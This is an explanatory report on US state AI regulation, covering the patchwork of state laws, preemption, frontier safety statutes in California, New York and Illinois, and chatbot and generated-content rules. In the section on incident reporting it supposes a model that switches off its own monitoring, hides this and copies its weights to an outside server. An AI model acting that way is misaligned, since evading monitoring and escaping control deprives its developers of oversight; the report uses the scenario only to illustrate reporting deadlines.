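# State AI laws and the patchwork problem: what differing rules mean for developers of frontier and general-purpose AI

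## How AI developers came to face many state laws at once

The United States regulates artificial intelligence mainly through its states. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, only narrow measures such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. State legislatures have written rules for chatbots, AI-generated images and text, software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and, in a few states, the most powerful models. These rules differ in whom they cover, what they require and how they define their terms, and people usually call the result a "patchwork". The debate is over who should write the rules for products that companies sell in all fifty states.

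State laws usually sort companies by role. *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025), by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, defines a developer as an organization that builds AI systems and a deployer as one that uses an AI system in its own business. A company that trains a language model is a developer, and a hospital that uses the model to sort patients' messages is a deployer. OpenAI is both because it builds models and runs ChatGPT on them.

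Some laws apply specifically to frontier models. *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a survey by the law firm Goodwin, gives the common definition of a frontier model as one that is trained on broad data, can be adapted to many tasks, and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Because of that threshold, the frontier laws reach only companies that can pay for very large training runs.

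### Why another state's law applies

A state can set conditions on what companies offer to people inside its borders. If a developer in Texas lets someone in Oregon use its chatbot, Oregon can apply its chatbot law to that use. The Constitution limits how far a state can regulate business done wholly elsewhere, but serving customers in a state is the usual basis for applying that state's law. Unlike physical goods, which a maker can introduce one state at a time, a model on a website is available in every state on the day of release unless the developer blocks some, so the developer faces all of those states' laws at once.

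Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws", wherever they have their headquarters. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup lobby group Engine, warns that a startup with users in twelve states may have to follow twelve separate rulebooks. That is the worst case, because the twelve states may instead have similar rules or none.

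A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, usually enforces its AI laws and can investigate and sue companies. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions. Oregon's chatbot law also lets individuals sue, which Engine considers especially dangerous for small companies because litigation is expensive. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026, apparently the first of its kind in the country, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

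State attorneys general can act against AI companies without an AI statute. Many states have sued over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have sued or are considering suits over AI agents that broke into other companies' websites. Legal 500 notes that the states have generally relied on broad consumer protection law in these cases. A developer can therefore be sued in a state that has never passed an AI bill, and a federal law that applied only to AI-specific state statutes would not stop such suits.

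### Floors and ceilings

Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state ones, so Congress can override state AI laws in whole or in part.

In a hypothetical example, State A requires a chatbot to remind users every three hours that it is a machine, State B requires a reminder every hour, and State C has no rule. Congress then passes a law that requires a reminder every two hours. Whether the federal law is a floor or a ceiling, it overrides A's weaker rule, and users in A and C get a reminder every two hours. If it is a floor, B keeps its hourly rule, and the developer must either run two versions of the product or follow B's rule nationwide. If it is a ceiling, it also overrides B's rule, and the interval is two hours in every state.

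A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and Congress can impose one without setting a federal standard. Without such a standard, no reminder rule would apply anywhere in the example until the period ended. According to MultiState, state leaders objected that the 2025 moratorium proposals would freeze state authority and put nothing in its place.

Preemption proposals also tend to exempt some state laws, which are listed in a savings clause. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) reports that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would bar states from regulating AI development but keep their powers over child protection, fraud and consumer protection. Exceptions this wide can matter as much as the preemption clause itself.

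### What the counts measure

The most quoted figures for 2025, 1,134 state AI bills introduced and 131 enacted, come from the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). The association (CCIA) is a trade group that wants Congress to preempt state AI laws. Goodwin instead cites a Stanford count of 150 laws for 2025, which comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Goodwin also puts the number of bills under consideration in 2026 at more than 1,500.

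Other trackers report different totals. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* covers the full year. So does the NYU Center on Technology Policy's tally, which its director, Brennen, gives in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The lowest count is in *The State of State AI* (2025) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data privacy.

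| Count for 2025 | Introduced | Enacted | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | 1,134 | 131 | AI bills on a list that the National Conference of State Legislatures last updated on July 10 |
| Stanford HAI | – | 150 | Laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence" |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | AI in a broad sense, including study committees, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition |
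| Brennen | – | 159 | AI laws, with 37 data-center laws counted separately |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 (some awaiting signature) | Bills that could affect private-sector development or deployment |

Counts of state AI laws differ partly because they were made at different times. For 2025, CCIA credits California with three AI laws, and Stanford HAI credits it with 20. CCIA used a list from July, before California's governor signed several of the state's best-known AI bills in September and October. Search methods also affect the counts. CCIA lists two new laws in Missouri and four in Rhode Island for 2025, while Stanford, using a text search, found that neither state had ever enacted one. Even figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures vary between accounts. One of its officers, in a talk that PYMNTS reported, spoke of roughly 1,000 bills and about 100 laws.

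The 2026 figure needs the same care. Engine also gives more than 1,500 bills, across 45 states, but Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), which used the Conference's tracker, reported just over 800 by March 20. More bills did not mean more laws. Brennen counted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier, and the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. Only about one bill in eight became law in 2025, by both CCIA's and MultiState's figures.

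Most of these laws impose no duty on model developers. Of the 144 that MultiState counted for 2025, 67 restrict the making or spreading of deepfakes, and only 28 place a mandate on private developers or deployers. In an earlier MultiState analysis, which counted 136 laws and 26 mandates for the year, 16 of the mandates bound deployers, mostly in narrow fields such as health care, algorithmic pricing and food delivery. The mandates on developers were also mostly narrow and dealt with companion chatbots or chatbots that pose as health professionals. The prominent broad mandate was California's SB 53, on frontier models. Bills that never passed also tended not to target developers. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the largest theme, with 223 bills, was government's own use and management of AI.

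The totals also understate the burden in some ways. A single law that demands yearly audits can cost a developer more than fifty laws that set up study committees. No tracker includes lawsuits under general consumer law. Deepfake laws can also apply to more than the person who made the image. Engine points to a California law that extends liability to companies that keep supporting a deepfake pornography service after notice, and it expects later bills to cover the makers of image generators. Someone also has to read all the bills to learn which ones matter, which Goodwin partner Gabe Maldoff considers a full-time job (*Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up*, Goodwin, 2026). Still, the totals mostly overstate the burden for the developer of a frontier model. By Engine's count, three states have passed frontier safety laws, namely California, New York and Illinois.

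### Duplicate, cumulative and conflicting duties

"Patchwork" covers three situations that cost a developer very different amounts.

Duplicate duties, where one piece of work satisfies two states' laws, are the mildest form of the patchwork problem. If two states each require a developer to publish an account of how it manages catastrophic risks, the developer writes one document and files it twice, though it still pays lawyers to check that the two laws mean the same thing. California's and New York's duties for frontier models are now close to duplicates because New York amended its law to track California's.

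Duties are cumulative when some states require more than others and a developer that meets the strictest requirements satisfies them all. Illinois adopted the California and New York requirements and added an independent audit. A developer that pays for the audit complies with Illinois law without breaking any rule in the other two states. Differing definitions often work this way too. Laws on automated decisions apply once software plays a large enough part in the outcome, and Goodwin notes that the threshold ranges from a "substantial factor" to Colorado's "non-de minimis" factor, meaning anything more than trivial. A company that applies the lower threshold everywhere satisfies both. Crenshaw's complaint also describes cumulative duties, because obeying the most restrictive law works only if doing so satisfies the others.

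If one state orders chatbot operators to keep conversation records for two years and another orders them to delete the records after thirty days, a developer cannot meet both duties for the same record. It may still be able to comply by handling users differently in each state, but it then has to build and maintain two systems. This approach fails when both laws apply to something the developer cannot divide, such as one conversation between users in the two states.

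CCIA argues that state legislation is heading in this direction. It describes vendors of workplace tools with users in several states, who must choose which state's law to follow and which state to leave. It also predicts that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws". It names no two existing laws that conflict. A year later CCIA put its case more mildly. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), which announces CCIA's 2026 survey of state AI legislation, warns of "varying definitions, obligations, and enforcement standards". That phrase fits duplicate and cumulative duties at least as well as conflicting ones.

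A state law can place a heavy burden on developers even if it doesn't conflict with any other state's law. If one state banned training models on recordings of children's voices, no other state's law would require developers to use them. But a developer generally trains a model once for the whole country, so the ban would in effect set a national rule. The developer would have to drop the recordings everywhere or keep the model out of that state.

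Duplicate, cumulative and conflicting state requirements call for different remedies. States can end duplication among themselves by accepting one another's filings. A federal ceiling would end cumulative duties, while a federal floor would leave them in place. Whether they should end depends on whether the benefits of the extra duty justify the burden. Everyone would consider a true conflict a defect, so the number of true conflicts matters a good deal.

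### From 2024 to December 2026

Colorado enacted the first broad state AI law in May 2024, with duties for both developers and deployers; 45 states considered AI bills that year, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*. On July 1, 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. California enacted SB 53 that September. In December, New York enacted its RAISE Act and President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one before the original had taken effect, and Illinois then became the third state with a frontier law. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding certain duties for frontier developers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to *November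 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). On November 19, Trahan outlined a rewrite that would turn the bill's preemption clause into a floor, but ten days later she had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

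## What the frontier safety laws require and where they differ

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the three laws share most of their text. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, came first and has applied since January 1, 2026. In March 2026 New York replaced the whole text of its RAISE Act with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which follows California's wording in long passages. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, became law in July 2026 and takes effect on the same day as New York's. Many summaries of RAISE still describe the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which imposed quite different duties.

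### The shared template

All three laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The 10^26 operations include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer becomes a large frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law firm Latham & Watkins considers these thresholds "materially identical" in the three states. Its *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too, if it operates there.

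The laws also define catastrophic risk in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. These laws don't cover biased hiring software or chatbots that encourage self-harm, even if the total harm is large.

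A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it reduces the risk, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages models it uses only in-house. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

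Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives contact details, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that AI companies already publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains this information. Large developers must also send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

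None of the three laws sets a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. They require each developer to follow a framework that it writes itself, and they penalize violations. The developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification, and a framework that promises little is easy to comply with. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, illustrates the gap with Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April 2026 because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. No authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold the model, and another company might have released it.

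A second gap is in the penalty clauses, which name only large frontier developers. A well-funded startup with a very large model and few customers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would face no civil penalty under any of the three acts for failing to do so.

### How the laws became lighter

Earlier bills went further. California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have placed duties on auditors and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, along with some cheaper fine-tuned versions. According to CSIS, even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

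Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, published in June 2025, which favored transparency, outside evaluation of models and whistleblower protections. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. A July 2025 amendment added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but the final text omitted it.

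SB 53 does little to answer Newsom's objection, since it also selects developers by computing power and revenue. In the act's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. The two bills differ mostly in how much they require of developers.

New York also loosened its bill, but after passing it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the June 2025 version, which barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version would also have let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature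 would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amended act does not include the release ban, or the audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in early drafts.

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" in which other states' bills moved quickly toward California's version once the state had enacted one that industry could accept. The same companies, researchers and advocacy groups also took part in most of these debates, and lawmakers in different states coordinated with one another. Illinois then partly departed from that version by requiring the outside audits that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker presented the law as a substitute for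 federal action, saying at the signing that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," according to Capitol News Illinois.

### Where the texts differ

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (final) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Same, except academic research at New York colleges and a state research consortium | Same as California |
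| Safety framework | Large developers describe how they "approach" ten topics | Large developers describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same topics | Same as California |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York |
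| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Regulator's rulemaking power | Only to designate federal incident-reporting standards | Broad, including new reporting and publication duties | No general power in the act |
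| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

Law firms compare the California and New York laws differently because they focus on different provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says key definitions now match but finds "a marked departure" in other provisions.

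Even the framework duties differ by a few words. California requires developers to describe how they approach each topic, while New York requires them to describe in detail how they handle it. A court might treat these as the same, or it might find that a page of general principles is enough in California but too vague in New York. A careful developer will write one detailed document and publish it for both states.

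New York's rulemaking power matters more in the long run. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may adopt rules to carry out the act and consider new reporting or publication requirements, for example on what a developer does after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. It can adopt rules that accept federal incident-reporting standards, and the state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can change the duties. The two laws match closely today, but the New York office could add duties without a vote by the state's legislature.

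New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement names the developer's contacts and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5 percent or more. Registration is a little like licensing, but neither law lets officials refuse a filing because they think a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

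California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California also shifts the burden of proof to the developer once an employee shows that a report contributed to, say, a dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. New York's final act has no whistleblower section, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity, so employees there must rely on any protection in general employment law.

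None of the three statutes requires something that another prohibits, so a developer subject to all three can comply by meeting the requirements of each. California and Illinois have also prevented a patchwork of local rules. California overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### Audits

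The Illinois audit is the largest addition to the template. Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. One of those requirements is that the developer follow its own framework, so the auditor also checks whether the company kept the commitments in it. The act does not require the auditor to test the models or judge whether those commitments were adequate.

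The developer and the auditor must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result of the audit. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The report must describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

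Few firms may be able to do these audits at first. Latham & Watkins notes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires. CSIS warns that legal duties on evaluators could discourage independent researchers from taking part. The Illinois penalty clause should ease that concern somewhat, because it applies to developers that fail to get an audit and does not mention auditors.

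California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how much those assessors were involved in assessing a given model. Connecticut's SB 5, a broader AI law, covers frontier developers in one part, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only California, New York and Illinois as having comprehensive laws that follow the common template. According to CSIS, Connecticut and Virginia have enacted a different model, based on independent verification organizations.

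### An incident on a Monday

Deadlines differ most for incident reporting. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, staff at a large frontier developer discover that one of its models has switched off its own monitoring, hidden the fact and copied its weights to an outside server. The company sells the model in the United States and Europe, and nobody has been hurt.

The copying alone would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because the theft or leak of model weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. The deception qualifies if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model's escape from its developer's control would plausibly demonstrate such a risk.

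The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is a voluntary document that sets out how companies that sign it will meet their duties under the AI Act. According to CSIS, a company has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious breach of its cybersecurity, ten days if someone has died, and fifteen if the incident harmed people's health, rights or property, or the environment. The escape of a model's weights is a cybersecurity breach, so companies have five days to report it.

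| | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Thursday, January 7, 9 a.m. | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Thursday, January 7, 9 a.m. | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice | Saturday, January 9 | The EU's AI Office |
| California | Tuesday, January 19 | The Office of Emergency Services |

If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which here means by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. That authority may be the local police, so a cautious developer would still file with each state agency by the ordinary deadline. In Illinois, the enacted statute sets that deadline at 72 hours, although the CSIS comparison lists it as 15 days, the same as California's.

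In this example, a developer that sends all its reports by Thursday morning meets every deadline. One report can serve all three states because each requires the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and a statement of whether it involved internal use of the model. All three also let the developer amend the report later. A hurried first report carries some legal risk because the laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

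A developer whose process is built around 72 hours can still miss a deadline. If the copying had knocked out part of a power grid, the European report would have been due in two days, on Wednesday. The reporting period may also start before Monday. California counts from discovery, but New York and Illinois count from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and an alert that an engineer read on Saturday might have been enough. A developer that wants one process for everything therefore needs to decide within 24 hours whether anyone is in danger, and to file within two days of the first solid evidence.

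However quickly a developer reports, it has to check each event against both the EU and state lists, because they cover different events. A single death that involves a model can be a serious incident under the EU Code. In the three states, it counts only if it results from a loss of control or unauthorized access to the weights, or if it is part of a catastrophe on the scale the statutes define. A model that deceives its developer without causing a breach or any harm is reportable in the states, but this does not appear on the European list as CSIS describes it.

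California's longer deadline has little practical value for a company that operates in all three states. The company could use the extra twelve days to investigate before reporting to California, but it would already have filed its first report with New York and Illinois.

### When federal rules can replace state duties

SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a designated federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard counts as complying with the state's incident rules as long as it does. If it breaches the federal standard, it also violates SB 53, so California's attorney general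 can sue. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard weakens.

The substitution covers only incident reporting. California still requires the developer to provide a framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks. New York has nearly the same clause, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report when filing it.

The Illinois General Assembly offered a larger exemption with stricter conditions. A developer that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with the entire act, including the framework and audit requirements. To qualify, the federal standard must match Illinois on incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government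 review of new frontier models. Latham & Watkins thinks a federal framework might qualify if the administration went beyond this and required audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

Whether a federal incident-reporting rule could replace the states' rules depends partly on its deadline. A ten-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's and could replace it, but it would be much weaker than the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois, and those states could hardly call it equivalent. A 72-hour federal deadline could satisfy all three states on timing. These clauses therefore let Congress or a federal agency reduce duplicate reporting without preempting any state law, but only if the federal rule is about as strict as the strictest state's.

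Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would also let a developer meet some of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or by entering into a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The three enacted laws accept only federal standards, so signing the EU Code does not excuse a developer from any of their duties.

### How many models the laws cover

CSIS compared six state bills, the EU Code, the international company commitments made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that they agree on how to govern a model, since all nine call for a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They agree much less on what to govern, including which companies and models the rules should cover and which harms should count.

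The three enacted state laws define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk in the same way. Most of the differences come from the defunct SB 1047, the EU's rules and a bill in Michigan. The EU places basic duties on models trained with at least 10^23 operations and its heaviest duties on those trained with at least 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold. Its AI Office can also designate smaller models as systemic risks.

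Of two pending state bills, one follows California's law closely and the other departs from it. Massachusetts S. 2630 copies California's thresholds, its 15-day deadline and its optional use of outside evaluators, so it would mostly duplicate existing duties. Michigan's HB 4668 bases its thresholds on computing costs instead of computing operations. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for its models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the sponsors had in mind models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of about $6 million. The Michigan bill would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. If it passed in that form, some developers would be subject to a frontier law only in Michigan.

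CSIS concludes that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, based on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, which would put them in the EU's top tier but outside the state laws.

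That conclusion is probably too narrow. Epoch can list only models whose training it has enough information to estimate, so a model missing from the list may still exceed the threshold. Outsiders may find it especially hard to estimate the computing used in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which the statutes add to that of the original run. In 2025, MultiState expected the original RAISE bill to apply to Google, Anthropic and Meta as well. CSIS also treats the $500 million revenue test as a condition for any coverage under SB 53, but the statute's transparency and incident-reporting duties apply to frontier developers of every size.

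Each developer knows how much computing it used, so the uncertainty about who is covered falls mainly on regulators and the public. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered. If California then changed its threshold and New York and Illinois kept theirs, the three laws would no longer cover the same models.

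## State rules for chatbots, generated content and automated decisions

The frontier laws apply to developers based on how much computing they used, while most other state AI laws apply based on what a product does. These other laws can therefore cover a small company with a modest model as well as OpenAI. For a general-purpose developer, the main ones deal with training data, AI-generated media, chatbots, and automated decisions about people.

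### Training data and generated media

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. According to Goodwin, the documentation must cover where the datasets came from and who owns them, why and how the data was collected, whether it includes personal information, and how it is licensed. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's system, so a startup that fine-tunes an open model may have to publish its own documentation.

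The statute requires only a "high-level summary". Cooley (2026) found in April that companies had not settled on a format or level of detail and that California's attorney general had offered no guidance. A federal court has denied one developer's request to block the law. Engine reports that New York legislators were advancing a nearly identical bill in 2026. A California bill, AB 412, would go much further by requiring developers to keep databases of all the copyrighted works in their training data. Engine argues that this would be technically and financially impossible for startups.

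California's SB 942 applies to providers of image, video and audio generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users. They must offer a tool that detects their own system's output, let users add a visible label, and put a hidden marker in the file. The law does not cover chatbots that produce only text.

A later act, AB 853, delayed the start of SB 942 from January 1 to August 2, 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from January 1, 2027, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from January 1, 2028. The platform duties matter because a hidden marker does little for the public unless the site displaying an image can read it. Washington, Arizona, Illinois and New York have also advanced bills on marking AI content. If those states chose different technical formats, a developer could probably put several markers in one file with some extra engineering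 work.

### Companion chatbots

Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and at least a dozen became law. Many of the bills target companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, predates most of these bills. The law firm Miller Nash describes Oregon's and Washington's reporting rules as modified versions of California's.

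SB 243 covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, most video-game characters, and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it could cover ChatGPT, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it mainly as a companion. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects companies to remain unsure whether general-purpose chatbots are covered.

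The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a narrower definition, covering only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. On a plain reading, this excludes a chatbot that remembers its users but never asks about their feelings unprompted. But Goodwin thinks companion laws could include many chatbots that draw on earlier conversations, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026) warns that undefined terms could catch businesses by surprise.

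Colorado's law, by contrast, covers any publicly accessible AI system that primarily simulates human conversation, according to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's summary of HB 26-1263. The law applies regardless of memory or emotional content, so it includes ordinary chatbots.

Enforcement varies too. Californians injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon uses the same amount, but Miller Nash points out that its law gives the attorney general no enforcement role, so only users can bring a case. California enacted a chatbot law with a private right to sue five months before Oregon did, although Engine calls Oregon's the first.

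Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond to users who talk about self-harm. Connecticut's SB 5 also contains chatbot and youth-safety rules.

Engine considers Tennessee's SB 1493 the most aggressive law of all. It says the law makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and lets courts order a model retrained or shut down. Read literally, that would outlaw training any chatbot, so Engine's one-sentence description probably leaves out important limits. Still, developers generally train one model for the whole country, so any Tennessee rule on training would have effects far outside the state.

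### One chatbot in five states

Suppose a company offers the same chatbot to adults and teenagers in California, Oregon, New York, Illinois and Colorado in the summer of 2027. The chatbot remembers past conversations, asks users how they are feeling, and talks with them about their personal lives, so it meets even Oregon's definition. The New York entries below come from Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Goodwin, and Goodwin also describes the Illinois therapy law, HB 1806.

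| Subject | What the states require | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | California and Oregon: if a reasonable person would think it was human. New York: everyone, at the start. Colorado: everyone, repeatedly and in response to the user | Duplicate in California and Oregon; cumulative elsewhere |
| Break reminders | California and Oregon: every three hours for minors, with a reminder that it is AI. New York: an AI reminder every three hours for everyone. Colorado: repeated AI reminders for minors | Duplicate in California and Oregon; cumulative elsewhere |
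| Crisis protocol | California, New York and Colorado: safeguards for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Oregon: also evidence-based detection, a link to the 988 lifeline, and further steps if the user remains at risk | Cumulative |
| Annual report on the protocol | California: to the Office of Suicide Prevention. Colorado: to the attorney general. Oregon: on the company's website | Largely duplicate, but filed separately |
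| Protection of minors | California: no sexually explicit images or encouragement. Oregon and Colorado: also limits on rewards and simulated emotional dependence. Oregon: also limits on romance and guilt. Colorado: also account tools for parents | Cumulative |
| Identifying minors | California: duties begin when the company knows. Oregon: when it knows or has reason to believe. Colorado: the company must estimate age | Cumulative |
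| Therapy | Illinois: AI may not replace a licensed therapist. Illinois, California and Colorado: no false claims of professional status | Cumulative |

None of these duties conflict. The company can meet most of the notice requirements with one design, in which the chatbot tells every user at the start that it is AI, repeats this at least every three hours with a suggestion to take a break, and confirms it whenever a user asks. The company would need to check that these reminders are frequent enough for Colorado. Adults in California would see reminders that their state doesn't require, which is allowed but may annoy them.

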